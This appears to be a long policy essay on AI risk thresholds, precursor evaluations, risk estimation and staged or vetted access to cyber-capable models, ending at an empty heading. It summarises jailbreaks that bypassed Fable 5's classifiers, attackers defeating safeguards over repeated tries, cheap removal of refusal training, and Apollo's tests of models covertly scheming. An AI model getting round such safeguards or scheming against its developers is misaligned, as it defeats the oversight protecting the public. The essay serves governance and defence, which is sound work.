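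A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it can tell a regulator months ahead whether the model will exceed a compute threshold. No other threshold offers this much notice. Training compute also doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to bring out the model's abilities. It is a rough guide to danger because models have gained new abilities largely through larger training runs, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They also advise regulators to update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

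### Why a fixed number drifts

As companies spend more on training, more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this happens. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, then examines three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share the same training recipe, so the differences between them show what extra compute achieves by itself.

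On this scale, ability rises by 0.168 for every unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. At the frontier, better methods add about 0.297 a year at the same compute. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, what took 10^26 operations takes about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later (10^26 ÷ 6²). The compute needed falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

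The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement at all to fiftyfold a year, mainly because their estimate from the Llama 3.1 models is much higher than those from the two older families, a difference they could not explain. They also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year, which would bring 10^26 down to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Chips also deliver about 30% more operations per dollar each year. Combined with the sixfold estimate, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years.

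Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the rule is for. The threshold has to rise to find the most advanced models but fall to find every model with a certain dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long. As the threshold falls, it will also catch more and more harmless models.

The threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates would have wrongly placed some of these models above the threshold, so a compute threshold needs to be paired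 with a requirement that developers report the actual figure.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to measure pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls with better methods as well as with more compute, so using it removes much of the drift.

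The proposed limit on pretraining loss is meant to slow AI that improves AI. It would be a poor guide to misuse risk, because pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than Kimi K3, but the two share a base model, so the limit would have applied equally to both.

### Wording a capability threshold

A capability threshold avoids these problems by referring to the ability itself, but the developer has to describe that ability in words. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that the early frameworks described abilities too loosely. For example, OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about what counts as meaningful.

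Cyber thresholds have the same weakness. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that companies had published by 2025. The table paraphrases five of them and adds the point on which assessors would most likely disagree.

| Developer | The model reaches the threshold if it can | Likely point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automatically find and exploit useful flaws | How well defended a target must be |
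| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help | How many systems are "many" |
| Google DeepMind | Give "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | What is sufficient, and what is severe |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks, beyond what public tools allow | Which public tools to compare with |
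| Microsoft | Give someone with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | What help is meaningful |

Claude Mythos Preview would clearly have reached OpenAI's "High" level, but "Critical" is harder to judge. An assessor could argue for "Critical" because the model found flaws in every major operating system and browser, or against it because the model failed to turn a flaw in cloud software into a working attack.

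Another problem with Amazon's comparison to public tools is that the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a more capable open model, so the next model has to be more dangerous to reach the threshold.

More precise wording would specify the test, the testing budget and the result that counts. For example, a threshold might be reached when a model finds ten serious unknown flaws in a chosen set of programs for less than $20,000. Observers could agree on whether that had happened. But developers could tune their models to do badly on that test, and tests quickly stop being informative, as Cybench did. A framework therefore needs both the general description, to identify the developer's concern, and a current test that an outside body replaces when it is no longer informative.

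### Leaving a margin

The trigger should also come before the point of danger. Suppose a model scoring 80 on some test would be dangerous without safeguards. Scores are rising by 4 points a month, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguards take four months to build. The tests may also understate the model's ability by 10 points. The score could rise for 3 + 4 = 7 months before the safeguards are ready, gaining 4 × 7 = 28 points, so the trigger should be set at 80 − 28 − 10 = 42.

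If progress doubled in speed, the trigger would have to drop to 14, and nearly every model would set it off. Faster testing and safeguards prepared in advance would then help more than a wider margin. Anthropic struggled with its sixfold buffer because the right margin depends on a rate of progress that nobody can predict well. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers at least assess how close each model is to a threshold, not only whether it has crossed it.

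### Earlier warning levels

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, propose a more detailed kind of warning. They would break each dangerous ability down into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes practice with tools, which takes good hand-eye coordination. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chains of events that could end in an accident.

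Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as a test revealed it, before release. In Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), the same skills also serve as triggers in companies' safety frameworks. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a common list, so that warnings from different companies mean the same thing.

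Hacking is an example of where a zoning scheme could help. A month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, such a scheme would have placed Claude Opus 4.6, which could find software flaws but rarely exploit them, one step from the red line.

Apollo Research's own tests give a reason for caution. In May 2024 it designed tests for two precursors of scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. The tests measured whether a model could reason about itself and about others while carrying out a task. In December it published tests of scheming itself. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), a short research note from Apollo, compared the two sets and found that the precursor tests were of limited use in predicting the later results.

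This does not refute the basic idea, because a skill can be necessary for something without making it likely. But it is a mistake to read progress through the zones as a countdown. The absence of a precursor is better evidence than its presence, provided the test for it is sound. It makes sense to test more closely and build safeguards when a precursor appears, and to wait for stronger evidence before restricting users.

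### Thresholds for biological tools

Most if-then proposals concern general-purpose models, including the six possible tripwires in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Berke, Haydon and colleagues propose a scheme for specialised biological software in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND published on 8 December 2026. The scheme links several hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses, including steps policymakers can take before a capability arrives. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond in anything close to real time.

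Biological AI tools fit badly into the arrangements designed for chatbots. They are often much smaller than frontier models, which is why President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Many come from university laboratories that have no safety framework and could not afford one. Others, such as funders, governments and the companies that make DNA to order, therefore have to do much of what an if-then commitment requires once a model crosses a threshold.

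In the experiment with AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, about 5% of the designs worked, so a laboratory would have to make about 20 designs to get one that works. At 50%, it would need only two. Suppose a set of rules had evaluators measure this success rate regularly, using only harmless viruses.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| At least 5% of a tool's designs work | The developer reports the result, and DNA suppliers check whether their screening recognises such designs |
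| At least 20% work, or screening misses more than 1 in 100 | Suppliers improve their screening before wider release, and only vetted laboratories get the full tool |
| The tool is likely to do as well with viruses that infect people or livestock | The developer keeps the weights private, and a government body reviews further work |

The percentages are invented, but the example ties each response to something people can measure, which is the main advantage of such a scheme. The lowest level matters most for preparation because a supplier cannot redesign its screening in a week. An even earlier trigger is possible. These tools learn from biological measurements, so when a laboratory starts to assemble a large dataset of a worrying kind, evaluators can begin to look for the ability it might produce.

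RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support among expert workshop participants for frameworks that tie concrete triggers to predefined responses. However, it is hard to get anyone to measure whether a trigger has been reached. If a university group publishes a tool and its weights on the same day, nobody has time to respond. Funders could solve part of this problem by requiring grantees to test their tools before publication.

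### Probability times severity

That example gives no reason for setting the second level at 20% rather than 10% or 40%. A risk threshold could provide one, because it sets a limit on acceptable expected harm.

Suppose a model raises the yearly probability of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.15%. The added risk is 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 expected deaths a year. A model that added ten percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack that would kill 50 people would also add 5 expected deaths a year. Many regulators would treat the two risks differently, and they set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

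Koessler and colleagues collected risk limits from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

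The model in the example adds a chance of 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the most lenient of those limits for 1,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that certain AI abilities would raise the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 by 1.2 percentage points, or 12,000 times that limit. If regulators took that estimate at face value and treated AI like aviation, they would stop the development of these models. But the estimate is a median of expert guesses, whereas aircraft engineers can count failures over millions of flights, so it is a poor basis for an automatic rule, though still a good reason to take the danger seriously.

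For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. For example, a government might tolerate at most a 1-in-10,000 added chance per year that a novice succeeds in a biological attack. Suppose analysts think that 20 novices a year would seriously try, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success today. The model could then add at most 5 in a million to each novice's chance, making success about six times as likely. That sixfold increase would become the capability threshold, and researchers could look for it in laboratory trials with harmless materials.

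The threshold depends on safeguards and on assumptions such as the number of attackers. If safeguards denied the model's help to nine in ten of these attackers, the same limit would permit a model that made success about 51 times as likely. With 200 attackers instead of 20, and no safeguards, the threshold would fall from six times as likely to one and a half times.

Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse a model, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A high estimate might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Even when used this way, a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. Such a limit also puts hacking and biological risks in the same units, so a developer can see whether it is guarding heavily against the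 smaller danger.

A company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to produce a low risk estimate. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have different assessors judge different steps of an attack, so that none of them can control the overall estimate.

### Bayesian networks

Someone then has to combine the separate judgements. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose doing this for cyber risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain question and each arrow shows that one answer affects another. Each box has a table of how likely each answer is, given the answers to the questions in the boxes pointing to it. When new evidence changes the probabilities in one box, analysts can use the rules of probability to update the rest.

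Their case study is phishing. A much simpler network than theirs, with invented numbers, might have three boxes: whether a criminal uses AI to write a message, whether it gets past the email filter, and whether the recipient falls for it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 60% | 40% |
| Gets past the filter | 10% | 5% |
| Recipient falls for it, if it arrives | 20% | 8% |
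| Overall success rate | 2% | 0.4% |

Across all messages, the success rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.4% = 1.36%. If a better filter lets through only 4% of the AI-written messages, the rate falls to 0.64%. We can also use the network to reason from an outcome to its cause. If an attack succeeded with the old filter, the probability that the criminal used AI is 1.2 ÷ 1.36, or about 88%.

A network improves on a capability test because it can include everything else that affects the harm. Some boxes hold test results, and others hold evidence about criminals and defences. Reports of real attacks can also update the network. For example, Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. Readers who disagree with the total can see which number to dispute.

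A network can still omit a method of attack, such as phone calls that imitate a colleague's voice, and produce a precise-looking percentage that doesn't reveal the omission. Phishing also suits the method unusually well because it happens constantly and companies can count it. A network for biological attacks would consist mostly of expert guesses. It could help identify which guess matters most, but not whether a risk is just above or below a limit.

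### Who decides, and whether benefits count

No calculation can determine how much risk is tolerable. AI companies currently decide this, usually without stating a figure, because releasing a model means accepting its risks. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit, since the public bears the harm. Companies can reply that officials know too little about the models. Officials don't always explain their own limits either. For example, the US government's threshold for cyber abilities is classified.

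Estimating a risk is different from accepting it. Companies and governments each know things that the other doesn't, so a good estimate needs information from both. Accepting the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it is a political decision, and a public body should make it openly, at least in broad terms.

It is harder to decide whether benefits should count. Ignoring them could lead a regulator to block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered, but counting them requires someone to compare a possible epidemic with better medicines and cheaper software. Maritime regulators faced a similar problem and borrowed a method from aviation that calculates the economic benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, this would leave out much of the value, because a scientific discovery may earn the developer almost nothing. It would also favour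 the company with the most optimistic sales forecast.

One possible compromise is the British safety law principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call the principle vague and say that it can hold back innovation, but it sensibly confines arguments about cost to risks below the upper limit.

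A public body could consider AI's benefits when it sets the upper limit, and then refuse to reconsider that limit for each profitable model. Some benefits belong in the risk estimate because they reduce expected harm. If a model that finds flaws lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, the developer should get credit for the reduction.

### Using the three together

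The division of labour that Koessler and colleagues propose seems preferable, but with a lower compute threshold than the American laws use. Many false alarms are acceptable if crossing the threshold only triggers a test. After Kaplan's disclosure, 10^25 operations looks like a better starting point than 10^26, although even this threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as methods improve.

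The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore go through a set of cheap automated tests. Most such models would need no further testing, so even a few hundred of them would be manageable. A model that reached a warning level would go on to expert exercises and trials, and its developer would start preparing safeguards. The safeguards would become compulsory at a capability threshold set below the danger point. Regulators would use risk estimates to review the threshold every year, and sooner after a serious incident.

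The rules also need a way to cover models below the compute threshold, including biological tools and small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The European Commission can already designate such a model if it is general-purpose. A good trigger for covering a model would be a high score on a public test of a dangerous ability, which anyone could report.

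## Do staged access and safeguards prevent misuse?

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can limit who gets access, block dangerous requests, or do both. OpenAI tried limiting access in 2019, long before frontier safety frameworks existed.

### GPT-2 and structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in convincing prose, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online and write spam or phishing messages. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime it watched for misuse and let several universities study the larger versions.

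By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners had found some reasons to worry. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.07 for text from the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing other researchers from checking its work. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Nearly three months later, OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse, so there was probably little harm for the delay to prevent.

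Each GPT-2 release was also permanent. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that under this approach the developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, which lets it enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw access. The developer can also correct a mistake after release and give different users different versions of the model.

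### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used structured access on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic did not plan a general release because it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to 11 partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

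Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. One partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Repairs there were much slower.

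| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to maintainers as of early June, and they had fixed 97. The head start therefore helped companies with paid engineers much more than it helped volunteers.

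In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic expected outsiders to take its word. Some secrecy is unavoidable because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that does not justify poor records of repaired flaws. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public lists of findings were inconsistent and did not add up to the 421 repairs Anthropic claimed. VulnCheck still considered such AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

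On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

### General release, withdrawal and return

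On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began storing all traffic from its strongest models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

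Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Fable came out before those 90 days had passed even for flaws Anthropic reported on 7 April, so organisations with unpatched software depended on Fable's safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. A week later it called its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It may have finished testing in between, but it had not explained in either of its Glasswing updates what test results would be good enough.

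The test results were fairly reassuring. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid programme without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The stakes were high. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in recent testing Mythos needed just 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw at the core of Windows.

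Three days after the release, the US government imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models could find the same flaws, so the jailbreak apparently gave access to nothing unique to Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

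The new classifier interrupts honest coding and debugging more often, however, and the shutdown took the model from defenders as well as attackers.

The company and the government also had no common scale for judging a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted one with its Glasswing partners. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. A jailbreak that revealed the famous Log4Shell flaw would have scored high in December 2021 but would score zero now, because ordinary scanners detect that flaw. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but as with other measures of marginal risk, the baseline moves as existing tools improve.

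### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised practice attacks and exploit development | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
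| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main checks | Identity, description of work, basic account security | Also evidence of expertise, background checks and stronger security | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

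Individual applicants must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier, and most members must let Anthropic retain their data. Members need separate approval to use the model on customers' behalf, and Anthropic does not yet allow products in which customers can prompt the model.

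Applicants attest to many of their own security controls, so part of the vetting depends on their honesty. A genuine security firm can also have an account stolen or employ someone who misuses it. Anthropic tries to limit these risks with rules on account security, such as phishing-resistant login methods, which it will require in all three tiers from 15 December.

On 5 February, before Glasswing existed, OpenAI launched a programme to vet users, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses requests less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was shifting its effort from limiting what models do to verifying who uses them.

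Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI wants to choose users by objective criteria and identity checks, so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify. But it has kept its most permissive models for fewer people. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*, describes a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, while most defenders were to use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that even vetted users could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into systems without permission.

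Anthropic started with a list of organisations it had chosen, while OpenAI let people apply. An application process can reach a small water company that no AI company has heard of, but it also creates more accounts that could leak. If each approved organisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Since October the two programmes have become much more alike. Both now give modest exemptions to large numbers of ordinary defenders and reserve the most dangerous work for a few, which seems the right way to handle this trade-off.

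### What each safeguard stops

The August 2026 GovAI review by Isabella Duan and colleagues covers data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and tests before release. Monitoring and access control work while people use the model. The tests inform the decision to deploy it and the design of the other safeguards.

Refusal training is the cheapest safeguard to run, because it needs no other system once the model is deployed. It stops people who ask openly for something harmful and give up when the model declines. An attacker who has the weights can undo the training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did so for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing.

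Classifiers can catch a harmful answer that the model should have refused to give, and they can examine the model's internal activity as well as text. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, covers "probes", simple classifiers that look for warning signs in this activity.

Anthropic trained classifiers for Fable 5 to separate four kinds of cyber request. They are meant to block work that mostly helps criminals, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk professional work, such as developing exploits. As a safety margin, they also block many lower-risk requests, such as scanning public systems. They are meant to allow requests to fix known flaws or analyse logs. With this margin, an attacker who gets just past the boundary usually obtains something fairly harmless, but the classifiers also block a good deal of legitimate work.

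Safeguards that block most individual attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard could block about 93% of attempts and still produce this result.

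Account monitoring can limit the number of attempts an attacker makes. If the developer closed the attacker's account after three tries, the chance of success would fall from 50% to about 19%. Monitoring can also connect requests that look harmless separately. But it often detects misuse only after the model has answered, so it helps less when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

Closing an account achieves little if the attacker can open another the same day. A determined group can get many accounts, as foreign developers reportedly did when they used fraudulent ones to copy Claude's abilities. Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. They also provide information that no classifier can get from the request itself, such as whether the person asking for an exploit works for a firm that tests banks' security with their permission.

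Safeguards on the developer's servers can't prevent misuse if someone steals the model's weights, so developers restrict which staff and machines can reach the weights and watch for large data transfers. This may be enough against ordinary criminals, but according to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. Limiting Mythos to vetted defenders probably does more to stop ransomware gangs than to stop foreign intelligence services.

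### Why the layers can fail together

Developers call this combination "defence in depth". Multiplying the layers' failure rates is a sound way to estimate its strength only if the layers fail independently. If they do, and each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests, the combined failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so about ten of every 10,000 harmful requests would get through.

The calculation assumes that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is seldom true of dual-use requests. A request that looks exactly like a security tester's normal work may get past the model's refusal training, the classifier and the person reviewing the account, all for the same reason.

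Suppose skilled attackers send 1,000 of the requests and disguise them well. Each layer misses 55% of these and 5% of the other 9,000.

| | Skilled attackers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by any one layer | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Missed by all three layers | 166 | 1 | 167 |

Each layer still misses 10% overall, but about 17 times as many requests get through as the simple multiplication predicted. Nearly all of them come from the skilled attackers.

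A fourth layer of the same kind would cut the total to about 92. A check that stopped nine in ten of both groups, whatever their requests looked like, would instead cut it to about 17. Identity checks come closest to this because they depend on different evidence, although skilled attackers are also better at stealing or forging an identity. A developer choosing another safeguard should therefore consider both how often it would fail and whether it would fail for the same reasons as the existing ones.

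Correlation is also a reason to test the whole system at once, because separate scores for each layer cannot show how often all of them miss the same attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) addresses how to turn the results of such tests into an argument that the remaining risk is below a stated level.

Outsiders can check such an argument only if developers publish enough detail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards. According to an earlier review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their biology safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information.

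### Blocked researchers

Even an accurate classifier blocks many honest requests, because they are far more common than harmful ones. If 100 of a million security-related requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 honest ones.

Biologists had a worse experience with Fable 5 because at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. It later sharply reduced this rerouting. An answer from a weaker model is better than none, but a researcher who needs the stronger model for a difficult problem still loses the benefit of using it.

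Vetted access restores some of what the classifiers block, but not equally for all users. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access but not for the tier that allows exploit development, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to identify a real business, but they favour established ones.

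Supporters of strict controls respond that, unlike a widespread attack, false alarms can be fixed. This justifies a wide safety margin just after release, when nobody knows how well the safeguards will work. It is a weaker reason to keep blocking the same work months later, when the developer has seen how people use the model and can exempt users it has checked.

### Countries and companies left out

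The 11 launch partners of Project Glasswing were mostly large American companies. When the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in June, selected US organisations again got access first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The October rules may exclude some honest defenders because of where they are. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Compulsion is a legitimate concern because a government could order a local security firm to use the model for spying. But a hospital in the same country needs protection as much as one in Boston, and may have fewer people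 to provide it.

Selective access can protect organisations that never receive the model. If Microsoft or a volunteer uses the model to repair a flaw in widely used software, everyone in any country who installs the update benefits. This is a good reason to give the makers of shared software access first. Doing so does little for hospitals that run custom programs, have machines too old to update, or cannot install updates quickly.

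Early access can also be a commercial advantage, because a security company with Mythos can offer customers a better service than a rival still waiting for approval. In August, Anthropic widened access to the model's cyber abilities through its security partners' products and created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits help small projects afford the model, but they do not provide more maintainers, who appear to be in short supply based on the figures from May.

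### Who should choose the defenders

A private company therefore decides which hospitals, banks and countries can defend themselves first. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees a breach of its policies, and a rejected applicant's main option is to apply again after seven days. In April a company could reasonably claim it had to act before any public process existed. That argument weakens as the programme grows from 50 organisations towards hundreds of thousands.

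Toh and Jain want regulators to run the system instead. They propose three tiers:

- AI for Learning would consist of deliberately limited models that anyone could use anonymously, with open weights.
- AI for Exploration would cover stronger models for research and business, with more registration and monitoring as ability rises.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, through interfaces that record each use, and nobody could publish its weights.

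An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest tier that any of these indicates would apply, so an education company could not avoid controls by describing a powerful hacking model as a teaching tool.

This would make the choices more accountable, but the highest-tier rule is too broad for current models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which let their users do very different things. If regulators classified the underlying model, Fable would fall into the top tier and ordinary users would lose access to it. If they classified each version together with its safeguards, Fable might qualify for a lower tier, but they would need to retest those safeguards after every important change.

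A regulator could also be slow, or favour domestic companies for political reasons. It would be more practical for a public body to set the criteria for vetted access, hear appeals and require companies to give reasons for refusals, while developers continued to run the accounts and watch for misuse. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it similarly suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to do this work.

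## How soon do restricted capabilities become widely available?

Vetting users protects the public only until someone else offers the same ability to everyone, because attackers who were turned away can then use a different model. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and it warned that they could release those models without safeguards against misuse.

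### How an ability spreads

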